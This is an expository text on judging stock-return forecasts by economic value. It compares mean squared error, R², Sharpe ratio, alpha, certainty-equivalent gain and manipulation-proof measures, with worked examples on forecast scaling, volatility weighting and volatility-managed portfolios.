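The two signals have the same MSE and the same gross gain. The calculation slightly understates the fast signal's gain after costs, because an investor facing trading costs would ignore small changes in the forecast and trade only on large ones. Campbell and Thompson left costs out of their utility gains because the best strategy with costs is hard to work out. They judged that the gains of 0.5% a year common in their results could cover substantial extra costs. That is plausible for the valuation ratios they studied, but would not be for a model whose forecasts change a lot from month to month.

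### Sharpe ratio, alpha and raw profit

Certainty-equivalent return is one of several ways to summarize a strategy's returns, and the others can rank a different strategy first. In this example, the market has an average excess return of 6% a year, and γ is 3.

| Strategy | Average excess return | Volatility | Market exposure (beta) | Sharpe ratio | Alpha | Certainty-equivalent return above bills |
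|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| B | 9% | 22% | 0.9 | 0.41 | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| C | 7% | 14% | 0.8 | 0.50 | 2.2% | 4.1% |

Strategy B has the highest raw profit and the highest alpha. Raw profit ignores risk, as if γ were zero. Alpha removes the return from market exposure (0.9 × 6% = 5.4% for strategy B) but doesn't adjust for the remaining risk. As Rácz notes, alpha doesn't show how much additional risk a manager took to earn it. Alpha also doubles if the investor doubles every position, so a high alpha may just reflect large positions.

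Strategy A has the best Sharpe ratio but takes so little risk that an investor with a γ of 3 prefers C. If that investor could borrow at the risk-free rate, quadrupling A would give an average excess return of 12%, a volatility of 20% and a certainty-equivalent return of 6.0% above bills, the best of all. The Sharpe ratio ranks strategies as if every investor could adjust the scale freely, while the certainty-equivalent return scores the positions actually held. With the ideal scale, the two are tied together:

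certainty-equivalent return above bills = (Sharpe ratio)² / (2γ)

This difference matters when forecasts are too large or too small. Without position limits, doubling every return forecast doubles every position. The Sharpe ratio doesn't change, but if the original positions were optimal, the certainty-equivalent return falls to that of Treasury bills. A high Sharpe ratio therefore doesn't show that an investor could have used the forecasts without rescaling them.

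Published studies often report both the certainty-equivalent gain and the change in Sharpe ratio. In *Forecasting Stock Market Returns*, Ferreira and Santa-Clara (2008) forecast the dividend yield, earnings growth and growth of the price-earnings ratio separately and added up the results. They report a certainty-equivalent gain of as much as 2.3% a year and a Sharpe ratio up to 77% higher than that of the historical-average strategy. The 77% sounds more impressive partly because the benchmark's Sharpe ratio was low. In Campbell and Thompson's example, a 36% increase in average return corresponds to a Sharpe ratio only about 17% higher.

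Pézier argues in *Rationalization of investment preference criteria* that most risk-adjusted measures in use are incompatible with any sensible utility function, and proposes using the maximum certainty-equivalent excess return instead.

### Scores that are hard to game

A fund manager who knows how clients measure performance can sometimes improve the measured result without skill. Rácz describes a manager who sells options that pay out only after a large market move and keeps the fund's money in risk-free assets. As long as no such move happens, the fund earns a steady premium with almost no volatility, so its Sharpe ratio is very high. Researchers can choose such a strategy by accident if they try many models and keep the one with the highest Sharpe ratio.

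Another way to inflate the Sharpe ratio is to stop taking risks after a lucky start. Suppose a fund averages 3% a month above bills for six months, with a volatility of 4%. If it then holds stocks with an average excess return of 0.5% and a volatility of 4.5%, its monthly Sharpe ratio for the year should be about 0.39. If it switches to bills instead, the ratio is 0.47. But the switch lowers the certainty-equivalent return of an investor with a γ of 3 by about 0.1% a month.

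The mean-variance formula handles that case properly, but an unusually large gain can lower the certainty-equivalent return it produces. A strategy that earns exactly 1% every month for ten years has a certainty-equivalent return of 1% a month. If one of those months instead has a gain of 101%, the certainty-equivalent return at a γ of 3 drops to 0.59%, because the gain raises the variance penalty by more than it raises the mean.

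Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with William Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, showed that gaming can substantially distort popular measures even when trading costs are high. They also worked out the conditions for a measure that resists it. With R(t) for the portfolio return, rf(t) for the risk-free rate and Δ for the length of a period in years, the measure is

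Θ = 1/[(1 − γ)Δ] · ln{ (1/T) · Σ [(1 + R(t)) / (1 + rf(t))]^(1−γ) }

Θ is the continuously compounded yearly return above the risk-free rate that a power-utility investor would accept for certain in place of the strategy. Rácz explains the purpose of each part of its form. It rises whenever any return rises, so the 101% month increases the score, from 1.00% to 1.31% a month if the risk-free rate is zero. It is concave, so borrowing to take more risk does not by itself raise it. Each period enters the sum separately, so the score does not reward cutting risk after early luck. The power form is consistent with standard theories of market equilibrium, so someone with no information cannot expect to improve the score by departing from the benchmark portfolio.

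For modest returns, Θ is close to the mean-variance certainty-equivalent return above bills. Rácz approximates it as the average excess return plus (1 − γ)/2 times the variance, per year. For log returns, this is equivalent to the usual formula, because the average log return is lower than the average simple return by about half the variance. An ordinary stock-timing strategy will therefore get nearly the same score from both measures, but the scores will differ for strategies with rare large losses or gains.

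An option seller who earns 0.1% a month above Treasury bills gets a Θ of about 1.2% a year, however smooth the returns are. That is modest, whereas the Sharpe ratio of very smooth returns would be huge. Θ still overstates the strategy's value if the test period contained no crash, because it is calculated only from the returns in that period.

The measure also cannot correct false data. The formula implies that a manager can improve the score by smoothing reported returns, although Rácz says otherwise. With a γ of 3 and a risk-free rate of zero, a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% gives an average score of −1.5% per period. If the manager reports the same total loss of 1% as two equal losses, the score rises to −0.5%. Smoothing also occurs unintentionally when assets trade rarely and their recorded prices lag behind their value.

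Researchers have used the measure to look for this problem. They compute Θ at a γ of 2 and again at 3, and derive a "doubt ratio" from how little the score falls. The ratio is roughly one plus twice the average excess return divided by the variance. In a study of 1,710 hedge funds that Rácz summarizes, 34 had a ratio significantly above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 80% of those. For US stocks, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 and a volatility of 4.5%, the doubt ratio is about 6.

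## When accuracy and utility rank forecasts alike

Under a few simplifying premises, mean squared error and certainty-equivalent gain are the same score in different units. Suppose an investor can hold one risky asset or Treasury bills, and knows that the variance of the asset's return is always σ². The investor follows the portfolio rule w = f/(γσ²), where f is the forecast excess return. In a month with excess return r, the portfolio earns w·r more than bills and has a variance penalty of (γ/2)·w²·σ². Substituting the rule for w gives

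w·r − (γ/2)·w²·σ² = (2·f·r − f²) / (2γσ²) = [r² − (r − f)²] / (2γσ²)

The forecast enters the last expression only through (r − f)², its squared error. Averaging over the test and subtracting the same average for the benchmark removes r²:

certainty-equivalent gain = (MSE of benchmark − MSE of model) / (2γσ²)

The benchmark's MSE is close to σ², so the gain is roughly R²/(2γ).

The relation holds in each month as well as on average. Suppose volatility is 4.5%, the model forecasts a return of 1%, the historical average is 0.5%, and stocks then lose 2%. The model's error is 3 percentage points and the historical average's is 2.5. Dividing the difference between the squared errors by 2γσ² shows that the investor who used the model did worse by 2.3% of wealth. Calculating the difference directly from the two investors' positions, 165% and 82% in stocks, gives the same answer.

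Campbell and Thompson's formula leads to nearly the same gain, but they assumed that the investor knows what the signal implies for expected returns. The equation above also covers forecasts that are biased, far too large or pure noise.

*Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion* (2016) connects fit and utility in model selection too. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models, subtracts a penalty for each estimated coefficient from in-sample fit. After a linear transformation, the criterion is an unbiased estimate of out-of-sample mean-variance utility. In the units used here, the penalty for each coefficient is 1/(γT) a month, where T is the number of months in the training data. With 20 years of data and a γ of 3, an extra predictor has to add about 1.7% a year to the in-sample gain to break even out of sample.

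### What the result depends on

Since 2γσ² is a positive constant, a lower MSE always means a higher gain. If the scores rank two models differently, at least one premise must be false.

| Premise | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Variance is constant and the investor knows it | The same squared error costs more in some months than in others |
| The investor can hold any position | Once a position reaches its limit, a more extreme forecast raises the squared error but leaves the position unchanged |
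| Positions are proportional to forecasts | Errors that don't change the decision cost nothing |
| Trading is free | Models with equal MSE can have very different costs |
| There is one risky asset | The cost of an error depends on the errors for other assets |
| The mean return is small relative to volatility | Timing adds noticeable risk of its own, which lowers the gain |

The assumption that positions are proportional to forecasts is stronger than it looks. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, which argues for tying forecast evaluation to decisions, uses a choice between two actions as an example. An investor who holds either all stocks or all bills faces such a choice. Forecasts of 0.1% and 5% both lead this investor to buy stocks, although their squared errors are far apart.

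MSE doesn't include trading costs. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) therefore proposes judging forecasts by the loss from the resulting decisions, after accounting for trading frictions.

The premise about small means matters because most studies replace w²σ² with the whole-test variance of portfolio returns, which also counts changes in expected return. For a correctly scaled forecast and a normally distributed signal, the gain becomes

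gain = [R²/(2γ)] · (1 − 3S² − R²)

where S is the asset's Sharpe ratio. At Campbell and Thompson's monthly figures (S² of 1.2% and R² of 0.43%) the correction removes only about 4% of the gain. At their annual figures (11.8% and 7.9%) it removes 43%, so the approximation is much worse for annual forecasts.

If S is above about 0.58 per period, even a correct forecast has a negative gain by this measure. Sentana (2004), in *Least Squares Predictions and Mean-Variance Analysis*, found a similar result for the Sharpe ratio. If an asset's Sharpe ratio is 1 per period, holding it gives a higher ratio than timing it with correct forecasts, which gives 0.93 when R² is 10%. A monthly ratio of 1 is about 3.5 a year, far above that of any stock index, so this result matters little in practice for monthly market timing.

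### Several assets

With more than one risky asset, utility still depends on squared errors, but they need different weights. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, work out the utility of acting on a set of forecasts without position limits. Their expression implies that forecast errors cost the investor

(1/(2γ)) · (μ − f)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − f)

μ is the vector of true expected returns, f is the vector of forecasts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the assets' variances and covariances. Ordinary MSE leaves out Σ⁻¹, so it is guaranteed to rank models in the same order as utility only if all assets have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

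If the assets are uncorrelated but differ in variance, the formula divides each squared error by that asset's variance. The total gain is then the sum of the individual R² values divided by 2γ, so the average R² ranks models as the investor would, but the pooled R² may not. In the earlier example of two assets with variances of 1 and 100, Model A had the higher pooled R², 1.9% against 0.1%. But if the assets are uncorrelated and γ is 3, trading on Model A would lose the equivalent of 0.5% a month, while trading on Model B would gain 1.7%.

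Correlation can matter even more. In this example, two assets each have a volatility of 5% a month, and their correlation is 0.9. Model C overestimates both expected returns by 0.5 percentage points. Model D overestimates one by 0.5 points and underestimates the other by the same amount. The squared errors are identical, but at a γ of 3 Model C's errors cost the investor 0.18% a month and Model D's cost 3.3%. Because the two assets are close substitutes, a small difference between their forecasts looks like a nearly riskless profit. An investor using Model D therefore holds too much of one asset and too little of the other, by 667% of wealth in each case.

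In *Lost in Translation*, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke (2024) studied this by taking a rolling average of past returns and moving it a fraction λ of the way towards the return that actually followed. They raised λ from 0 to 10%. Every forecast error shrinks by the fraction λ, so R² relative to the rolling average is 2λ − λ², which reaches 19% at λ = 10%. The Sharpe ratio rose with accuracy when they timed the US stock market as a whole. When they optimized portfolios of US industries, it rose at first and then fell or fluctuated, which they attribute to widely dispersed forecasts that produced extreme weights.

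Likely causes of that result are errors in the estimated covariances and the effect of very uneven positions on the Sharpe ratio. The weighting of errors can't explain it, because if every error shrinks by the same fraction, the weighted sum of squares falls too, whatever the covariance matrix. Utility should therefore have risen with λ if the other premises had held. In a *Journal of Forecasting* article, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke derive a risk-adjusted error measure for several assets. They show that root mean squared error, the square root of MSE, is a special case of it under "quite restrictive simplifying assumptions".

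### Return and leverage

Studies that find a conflict between accuracy and economic value often measure economic value by the Sharpe ratio. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, provide a decomposition that makes the source of this conflict easy to see. They consider a timing strategy in one asset, with a position equal to the forecast, and choose units in which the unpredictable part of returns has a variance of 1. Expanding the squared error gives

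MSE = mean squared return − 2E + L

where E is the strategy's expected return and L is its mean squared position, which they call leverage. A higher expected return lowers MSE and larger positions raise it.

For an investor with a γ of 1, the same two quantities determine the other scores. Against a forecast of zero, and with the small amounts of predictability typical of monthly returns:

| Score | In terms of E and L |
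|---|---|
| R² | (2E − L) / mean squared return |
| Certainty-equivalent gain | (2E − L) / 2 |
| Sharpe ratio | about E / √L |

If the forecast equals the true expected return every month, E equals L. Kelly and colleagues write that the leverage is then "exactly justified by the predictive benefits of the strategy". If E is positive but less than half of L, the Sharpe ratio is positive but R² is negative. The certainty-equivalent gain is also negative, because it has the same numerator as R².

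Kelly and colleagues judge strategies by their Sharpe ratios and conclude that a market timer can make significant profits from a model with a negative R². Their argument is sound for an investor who can choose how much to invest in the strategy. But an investor who put the forecasts into the portfolio rule without limits would be worse off than with a forecast of zero. Changing γ wouldn't help, since the gain, R²/(2γ), would still be negative.

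R² and the Sharpe ratio conflict only for imperfect forecasts. Sentana compared least-squares forecasts, which minimize MSE, with the linear forecasts that maximize the Sharpe ratio. If the variance is constant and the signals are normal, both give the same Sharpe ratio when the asset's mean excess return is zero. With Campbell and Thompson's monthly figures, his formulas give a Sharpe ratio of 0.1257 for both, with a difference only in the sixth decimal place. So minimizing MSE comes very close to maximizing the Sharpe ratio. Maximizing the Sharpe ratio doesn't necessarily minimize MSE, because any positive multiple of the best forecast has the same Sharpe ratio and most multiples have a worse MSE.

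### A forecast that is too large

An example with a two-valued signal shows how much the scores can differ. An asset has a volatility of 4.5% a month and an average excess return of zero. Its expected excess return is 0.45% in half of the months and −0.45% in the other half. A forecaster who knows each month's expected return has an R² of 1%, the highest possible. At a γ of 3, the investor buys or sells short an amount equal to 74% of wealth, for a certainty-equivalent gain of 2% a year over holding bills.

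Multiplying every forecast by a number k scales the strategy's expected return by k and its variance by k². R² and the gain are therefore both multiplied by 2k − k². In the table, the second-to-last column shows results with the position capped at 100% of wealth in either direction.

| k | Forecast | R² | Position without limits | Gain without limits, per year | Gain with limits, per year | Sharpe ratio, per year |
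|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.225% | 0.75% | ±37% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.35 |
| 1 | ±0.45% | 1% | ±74% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.35 |
| 2 | ±0.90% | 0% | ±148% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.35 |
| 3 | ±1.35% | −3% | ±222% | −6.0% | 1.8% | 0.35 |
| 5 | ±2.25% | −15% | ±370% | −30.0% | 1.8% | 0.35 |

When k is 3, the forecast has the right sign as often as before, and the Sharpe ratio is unchanged. But R² is −3%, and the investor who trades without limits loses the equivalent of 6% a year. The strategy earns an average of 12% a year, three times as much as at the right scale, but its variance penalty is 18%, nine times as much.

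The position limit turns the 6% loss into a gain of 1.8% a year and leaves R² at −3%. It also moves the forecast with a k of 5 ahead of the one with a k of 0.5, which is far better without limits. The gains with limits are 1.8% and 1.5%, although the forecast with a k of 5 has an R² of −15%. When a study reports a negative R² and a positive certainty-equivalent gain, its forecasts may therefore be useful but much too large, with a limit that happens to bring the positions back to a sensible size. With a limit of 200%, the investor with a k of 3 would lose 3.8% a year.

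Limits can also change which model is best to train. In decision-focused learning, the training procedure chooses a model's coefficients to maximize the utility of the resulting portfolio, where ordinary regression would minimize squared error. Nosaka, Ikeda and Takano (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation*, compared several versions of this on exchange-traded funds from 2016 to 2025. One set of funds covered eight national stock markets and the other covered nine US sectors. The investor had to be fully invested and could not sell short. These are the ratios of yearly return to volatility, without subtracting the risk-free rate:

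| Method | National markets | US sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on utility, with the short-sale limit | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Trained on squared error | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Trained on utility, ignoring the short-sale limit | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Holding the S&P 500 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Training on the wrong utility function did worse than training on squared error, plausibly because the model without the limit learned to support long-short bets that the investor could not make. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because the winning model also had a regularization penalty, which Nosaka and colleagues tuned for the highest Sharpe ratio in an earlier period. The winning model also beat holding the S&P 500 by only a small margin, over just ten years.

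Lee and colleagues trained models on mixtures of utility and MSE, using daily returns of the stocks in two US indexes, again without short sales. In their test on the Dow Jones stocks, more weight on utility made the forecasts less accurate but improved the decisions. The models increasingly overestimated the stocks they selected and underestimated the rest. When the rules allowed it, the model trained only on utility put everything in a single stock.

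With a short-sale limit, lowering the forecast for a stock that the portfolio already excludes doesn't affect the investor, however much it adds to MSE. Models with some weight on utility had a higher Sharpe ratio than the pure MSE model in 27 of 32 cases, but the gains were uneven and the best mixture varied. With the lowest risk aversion on the Dow stocks, the Sharpe ratio was 0.68 with pure MSE, 1.23 with an even mixture and 0.59 with pure utility.

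### Choosing the scale in advance

A defender of the Sharpe ratio can reply that an investor whose forecasts are three times too large should just divide them by three. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a single predictor whose estimated coefficient is many times its true size. The forecasts have a negative R² only because their variance is too high, and they are as informative as correctly scaled forecasts.

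The difficulty is knowing the right divisor before the test begins. The best multiplier for a set of forecasts is

mean of (forecast × return) / mean of forecast²

which is E/L in the notation above. Calculating it from the test returns would use future data. If the investor estimates it from N earlier months, the expected share of the best possible gain that remains is about

1 − 1/(N·R²)

where R² is the value at the ideal scale. In the two-valued example, with an R² of 1%, it takes 100 months of past forecasts before rescaling is expected to do better than ignoring the forecasts altogether. After 20 years, the investor can expect 58% of the best gain, or about 1.2% a year. For a signal with an R² of 0.43%, merely breaking even takes more than 19 years.

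In-sample results are a poor guide to position size. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) defines the replication ratio as the fraction of the in-sample Sharpe ratio that remains out of sample. This fraction is lower when the true signal is weaker. A strategy's ideal volatility is its Sharpe ratio divided by γ, so an investor who relies on an inflated Sharpe ratio takes too much risk. If the replication ratio is 50%, that investor holds twice the ideal position and gains nothing from the forecasts.

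The defender still has a good point, because volatility is much easier to estimate than expected return. At a k of 3, the strategy's volatility is 34% a year, and an investor could see from past data that this is too high. Scaling the positions to a target of 10% a year would give a gain of 2.0%, almost the maximum, without any estimate of the best multiplier. But choosing a target means assuming something about the forecasts' quality. The 10% target works here because the true Sharpe ratio is 0.35. If the ratio were 0.10, the same target would give a gain of −0.5% a year.

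A single multiplier also can't fix forecasts whose scale keeps changing, as may happen when a researcher re-estimates a flexible model every month. Suppose the forecasts have the right scale in half of the months and are five times too large in the other half, with no way to tell in advance which months are which. Even the best constant multiplier recovers only 69% of the possible gain. In this case the Sharpe ratio reflects part of the problem, falling by about 17%.

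## How market volatility enters each measure

A lower MSE guarantees a higher certainty-equivalent gain only if the variance of returns is constant, but the variance of stock returns changes a lot over time. *Weighted Least Squares Estimates of Return Predictability Regressions* (Johnson, 2016) used past returns to forecast the volatility of the US market from 1927 to 2013. The forecasts were typically between 15% and 20% a year but rose above 50% around 1929, 1987 and 2008. These swings affect MSE, R-squared and certainty-equivalent gain differently.

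### Errors grow with volatility

If a forecast explains a share R² of the return variance σ², its expected squared error is (1 − R²)·σ². In a market with a volatility of 8% a month, a forecast that explains 5% of the variance, which would be extraordinary, has an MSE of 0.95 × 64, or about 61 squared percentage points. A forecast with no skill has an MSE of 9 in a market with a volatility of 3% a month, so the skilled forecast's MSE is almost seven times as large.

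Differences in MSE between periods or markets mostly reflect differences in volatility. Similarly, a correlation between a model's MSE and a volatility index such as the VIX arises mostly because errors are larger when returns are more volatile, even if the model's skill doesn't change. Suppose volatility is 3% in half of all months and 8% in the other half, returns are normally distributed, and the forecasts have no skill. The correlation between the monthly squared error and volatility is then 0.39. If calm and turbulent spells last whole years and a researcher uses yearly MSEs, the correlation rises to 0.83, because averaging removes much of the noise in the individual errors. Mean absolute error and root mean squared error have a milder form of the same problem, because they grow in proportion to volatility rather than its square.

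R-squared corrects for this higher level of error, because the benchmark's MSE rises too. But it still gives turbulent months most of the weight, for the same reason that a pooled R-squared gives more weight to volatile assets. If volatility is 3% in half the months and 8% in the other half, the turbulent half gets 88% of the weight. A single month can also matter a lot. Johnson points out that the VIX peaked at 80% in October 2008, which implied a volatility of around 23% for the next month, more than four times the median. In the MSE, a month like that counts as much as 16 ordinary months.

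### How an investor weights the same errors

If an investor knows each month's variance σ(t)² and uses it in the portfolio rule, the algebra from the constant-variance case still works within each month, but the variance now stays inside the average:

certainty-equivalent gain = average of [(benchmark's squared error − model's squared error) / (2γσ(t)²)]

The certainty-equivalent gain weights each reduction in squared error by the inverse of the variance. If volatility is 3% in a calm month and 8% in a turbulent one, the same reduction adds about seven times (64/9) as much to the gain in the calm month, because the investor takes a position about seven times as large on the same forecast.

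These weights can reverse the ranking of two models. In one example, the market spends half its months at each volatility, the investor has a γ of 3, and the benchmark forecast is zero. Model A reduces the expected squared error by 0.00006 in turbulent months only, and Model B reduces it by 0.00003 in calm months only.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in turbulent months | 0.00006 | 0 |
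| Reduction in calm months | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Average reduction in MSE | 0.00003 | 0.000015 |
| R² | 0.82% | 0.41% |
| Certainty-equivalent gain, per year | 0.9% | 3.3% |

Model A has twice Model B's R² but less than a third of its certainty-equivalent gain. Each model's R² is its average reduction in MSE divided by the benchmark's MSE, which is 0.00365, the average of 0.03² and 0.08². Model A's gain in each turbulent month is 0.00006 divided by 2 × 3 × 0.0064, or 0.16%, which amounts to 0.9% a year when half the months are turbulent. Model B's gain in each calm month is 0.00003 divided by 2 × 3 × 0.0009, or 0.56%, which amounts to 3.3% a year.

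If the forecasts equal the true expected returns, Model B's investor holds about 200% of wealth long or short in calm months. The result doesn't depend on positions this large, since limiting them to 150% in either direction only lowers B's gain to 3.1%. The reversal also doesn't require the investor to know when volatility is high. If the investor uses the average variance every month, A's gain is 0.4% a year and B's is 1.4%. An investor trading on A then takes positions that are much too large in turbulent months. Trading on B leads to positions that are too small in calm months, which reduces the gain by less.

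There is an accuracy score that ranks these models as the investor would. It divides every squared error, the model's and the benchmark's, by that month's forecast variance before averaging:

weighted R² = 1 − Σ [(r − f)² / σ(t)²] / Σ [(r − b)² / σ(t)²]

where f is the model's forecast and b is the benchmark's. Model A's weighted R² is 0.47% and Model B's is 1.67%. The gain is close to the weighted R² divided by 2γ, just as it was close to the ordinary R² divided by 2γ under constant variance. Position limits, trading costs and errors in the variance forecasts can still make the two disagree.

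Cederburg and colleagues found, in their study of 26 published predictors, that strong statistical evidence for a predictor doesn't guarantee that it is worth much to an investor. Its value may be small if its most extreme readings come mainly in turbulent periods, if it changes quickly from month to month, or if its distribution has fat tails. They report that several popular predictors have these properties.

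### Estimating with the same weights

Inverse-variance weights are also useful for fitting the regression. Ordinary least squares gives squared errors the same weight in turbulent and calm months, even though returns in turbulent months are noisier and so a worse guide to the expected return. *A Fresh Look at Return Predictability Using a More Efficient Estimator* (Johnson, 2019) divides each squared error by the variance forecast for that month and minimizes the sum, which makes the estimates around 25% more efficient. The same sum determines the investor's gain in the formula above.

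The 2016 version of the paper explains the procedure:

1. Measure each month's realized variance by adding up squared daily returns.
2. Regress it on the realized variance of the previous month and the previous year, and use the fitted values as variance forecasts.
3. Divide the return, the predictor and the constant by the square root of the variance forecast.
4. Run ordinary least squares on the results, without a separate intercept.

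The fitted line still has the form r = a + b·x. Dividing only the return by volatility, as many machine-learning studies do, gives a different model, in which x predicts return per unit of volatility.

Johnson simulated return histories with realistic volatility to measure how much the weights help. With the dividend-price ratio as the predictor, the weights reduced the standard deviation of the estimated coefficient from 0.440 to 0.333. When the predictor did forecast returns, ordinary least squares failed to detect the relationship in 37% of the simulated histories, compared with 15% for the weighted method. Adding substantial noise to the variance forecasts cut the improvement in precision from 24% to 14%, so the forecasts don't have to be very accurate to be useful.

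On real data the improvement was smaller but fairly consistent. Across 16 traditional predictors, the average monthly out-of-sample R², adjusted for the number of coefficients, rose from −0.39% to −0.22%, with increases for 11 of them. Certainty-equivalent returns rose by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year. The average R² remained negative, so better weights did not make the typical predictor more accurate than the historical average. The improvement in ordinary R² is still notable, because that measure puts most of its weight on the months to which the new method gives less weight.

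The weights also weakened the evidence for some predictors, including the variance risk premium, which is the gap between the variance implied by option prices and a statistical estimate of it. With ordinary least squares, the premium appeared to forecast returns over the next month and quarter. Johnson found that this result came from a few observations in very volatile periods and became insignificant with inverse-variance weights. But the weighted estimates were often still large, and Johnson concludes that 25 years of data is too little to determine whether the premium predicts returns.

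Another test used nine deliberately implausible predictors, including New York's weather and the positions of planets. Three forecast the market significantly with ordinary least squares. With the weights, only the angle between Mars and Saturn did, and the nine were not jointly significant.

### Separating return forecasts from variance forecasts

An investor can also gain from a better variance forecast while the return forecast stays the same. Suppose the expected excess return in the two-regime market is 0.5% every month and the investor forecasts exactly that. An investor with a γ of 3 who uses the average variance holds 46% in stocks every month and has a certainty-equivalent return of 1.4% a year above Treasury bills. If the investor uses the true variance instead, the stock holding is 185% in calm months and 26% in turbulent ones, and the certainty-equivalent return rises to 3.2%.

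The return forecasts are identical and so have the same MSE and R², which means the difference of 1.8% a year comes entirely from the variance forecast. The annual Sharpe ratio rises from 0.29 to 0.43 because the positions change by different multiples in calm and turbulent months.

This benefit depends on how expected returns change with volatility. If investors demand a higher expected return for holding stocks when volatility is high, an investor who sells when volatility rises gives up that extra return. The table keeps the average expected return and the investor's forecast at 0.5% but changes how the true expected return varies with volatility.

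| True expected return | Calm months | Turbulent months | Effect of using the true variance, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50% | 0.50% | +1.8% |
| Proportional to volatility | 0.27% | 0.73% | −0.4% |
| Proportional to variance | 0.12% | 0.88% | −1.8% |

In the bottom row, the ideal stock weight is the same every month. A perfect variance forecast makes the investor worse off because the return forecast paired with it is wrong in both regimes.

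When a new return model comes with its own variance forecast, a researcher can find out which forecast produced the gain by running the strategy with every combination of return and variance forecasts. In the next example, the true expected return is 0.2% or 0.8% with equal probability, regardless of volatility, and the model forecasts it correctly. Its R² against the historical average is about 0.25%. Each cell shows the annual certainty-equivalent return above bills.

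| Return forecast | Average variance | True variance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average (0.5%) | 1.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Model (0.2% or 0.8%) | 1.9% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Difference | 0.5% | 1.1% | |

A study that compared only two cases, the historical average with the average variance and the return model with the true variance, would find a gain of 2.9% a year. The return model contributes 0.5 percentage points of that gain if the investor doesn't forecast variance and 1.1 points if the investor does. It adds more in the second case because the investor can bet more heavily on it in calm months. With more than two return models, the crossed table also shows whether their ranking depends on the variance forecast.

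In *Sequential learning, predictability, and optimal portfolio returns*, Johannes, Korteweg and Polson ran a similar test on almost 80 years of US data. Their investor has power utility, learns about the models as data arrive, and allows for uncertainty about the estimated coefficients. At a γ of 4, a model with constant expected return and constant variance gave a certainty-equivalent return of 4.77% a year. Letting both vary, with net payouts to shareholders (dividends plus share repurchases minus new issues) as the return predictor, raised it to 6.85%. Letting only one vary did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

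This suggests that return and variance forecasts work best together, but it doesn't fully separate their effects. When the model of Johannes and colleagues allows volatility to vary, it also gives calm months more weight, for the same reason Johnson's regression does. So the return forecasts change as well as the positions. A clean crossed design would pair each set of return forecasts, unchanged, with every variance forecast.

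*The Economic Value of Predicting Stock Index Returns and Volatility* compares timing strategies on the S&P 500 from 1954 to 2001. Strategies that timed both returns and volatility were worth more to a mean-variance investor than those that timed only returns. The success of both kinds of timing varied considerably over the period.

### How much volatility timing is worth

Volatility timing means holding less of an asset when its forecast volatility is high. Fleming, Kirby and Ostdiek (2001), in *The Economic Value of Volatility Timing*, tested it because volatility models explain little of the variation in squared returns, which had led some researchers to doubt that the models were useful. They found that investors with short horizons did better with volatility timing than with fixed portfolios that had the same target return and volatility. The result held after accounting for trading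 costs and estimation error. However, their investor allocated money among several assets, and Johannes and colleagues object that an earlier version of the study used information about average returns that an investor would not have had at the time.

Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, tested a strategy on the US market from 1926 to 2015. Each month, they divided the market position by the previous month's realized variance, without forecasting returns. The strategy had an alpha of 4.86% a year relative to the market, with a standard error of 1.56%. A return-forecasting strategy that also scales its positions by variance could therefore have a large alpha even if its return forecasts were worthless.

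The strategy works because last month's volatility predicts this month's volatility well and this month's average return very poorly. The market was therefore closest to the top row of the table above, where the expected return is constant. Moreira and Muir also found that after a sudden rise in variance, expected returns rise by much less but stay high for longer. They estimate that an investor should cut the stock position by about half after a typical shock and then gradually rebuild it. Volatility timing is thus more useful for monthly decisions than for yearly ones, and the alphas do shrink if the investor trades less often.

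Moreira and Muir put the utility gain from timing volatility at about 65%, compared with 35% for timing expected returns. The 65% assumes the investor knows the best mix of the original and scaled portfolios. Just replacing the average variance in the portfolio rule with the latest variance gives about 60%. The gain in the two-regime example was more than 130% because volatility swings more than usual there and the investor knows the variance exactly.

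The strategy also requires borrowing. Its position was more than 2.6 times wealth in 10% of months and more than 6 times wealth in 1% of months. Limiting the position to 1.5 times wealth reduced the alpha to 3.10%, and forbidding borrowing reduced it to 2.12%. The Sharpe ratio hardly changed in either case.

Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*, repeated the exercise with 103 stock strategies and reached a much less favorable conclusion:

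| Test | Result for 103 strategies |
|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio of the scaled version against the original | Higher for 53, lower for 50 |
| Alpha of the scaled version relative to the original | Positive for 77, negative for 26 |
| Certainty-equivalent return from adding the scaled version in real time | Lower for 72 |

The alphas mostly agree with Moreira and Muir's results. But a positive alpha only means some mix of the scaled and original portfolios would have had a better Sharpe ratio than the original. The best mix depends on average returns over the whole test, which an investor learns only afterwards. When Cederburg and colleagues estimated the mix from past data, the result was usually worse than holding the original strategy. For the market, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.42. They attribute the worse performance to unstable relations between the scaled and original portfolios.

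The real-time test is demanding because the investor has to estimate the average returns of two portfolios, and errors in those estimates can hide a benefit from volatility timing. But the direct comparison of Sharpe ratios needs no such estimates, and the scaled and unscaled strategies almost tie. Only eight of the 103 strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio after scaling. Most of the evidence for scaling comes from momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and sell recent losers.

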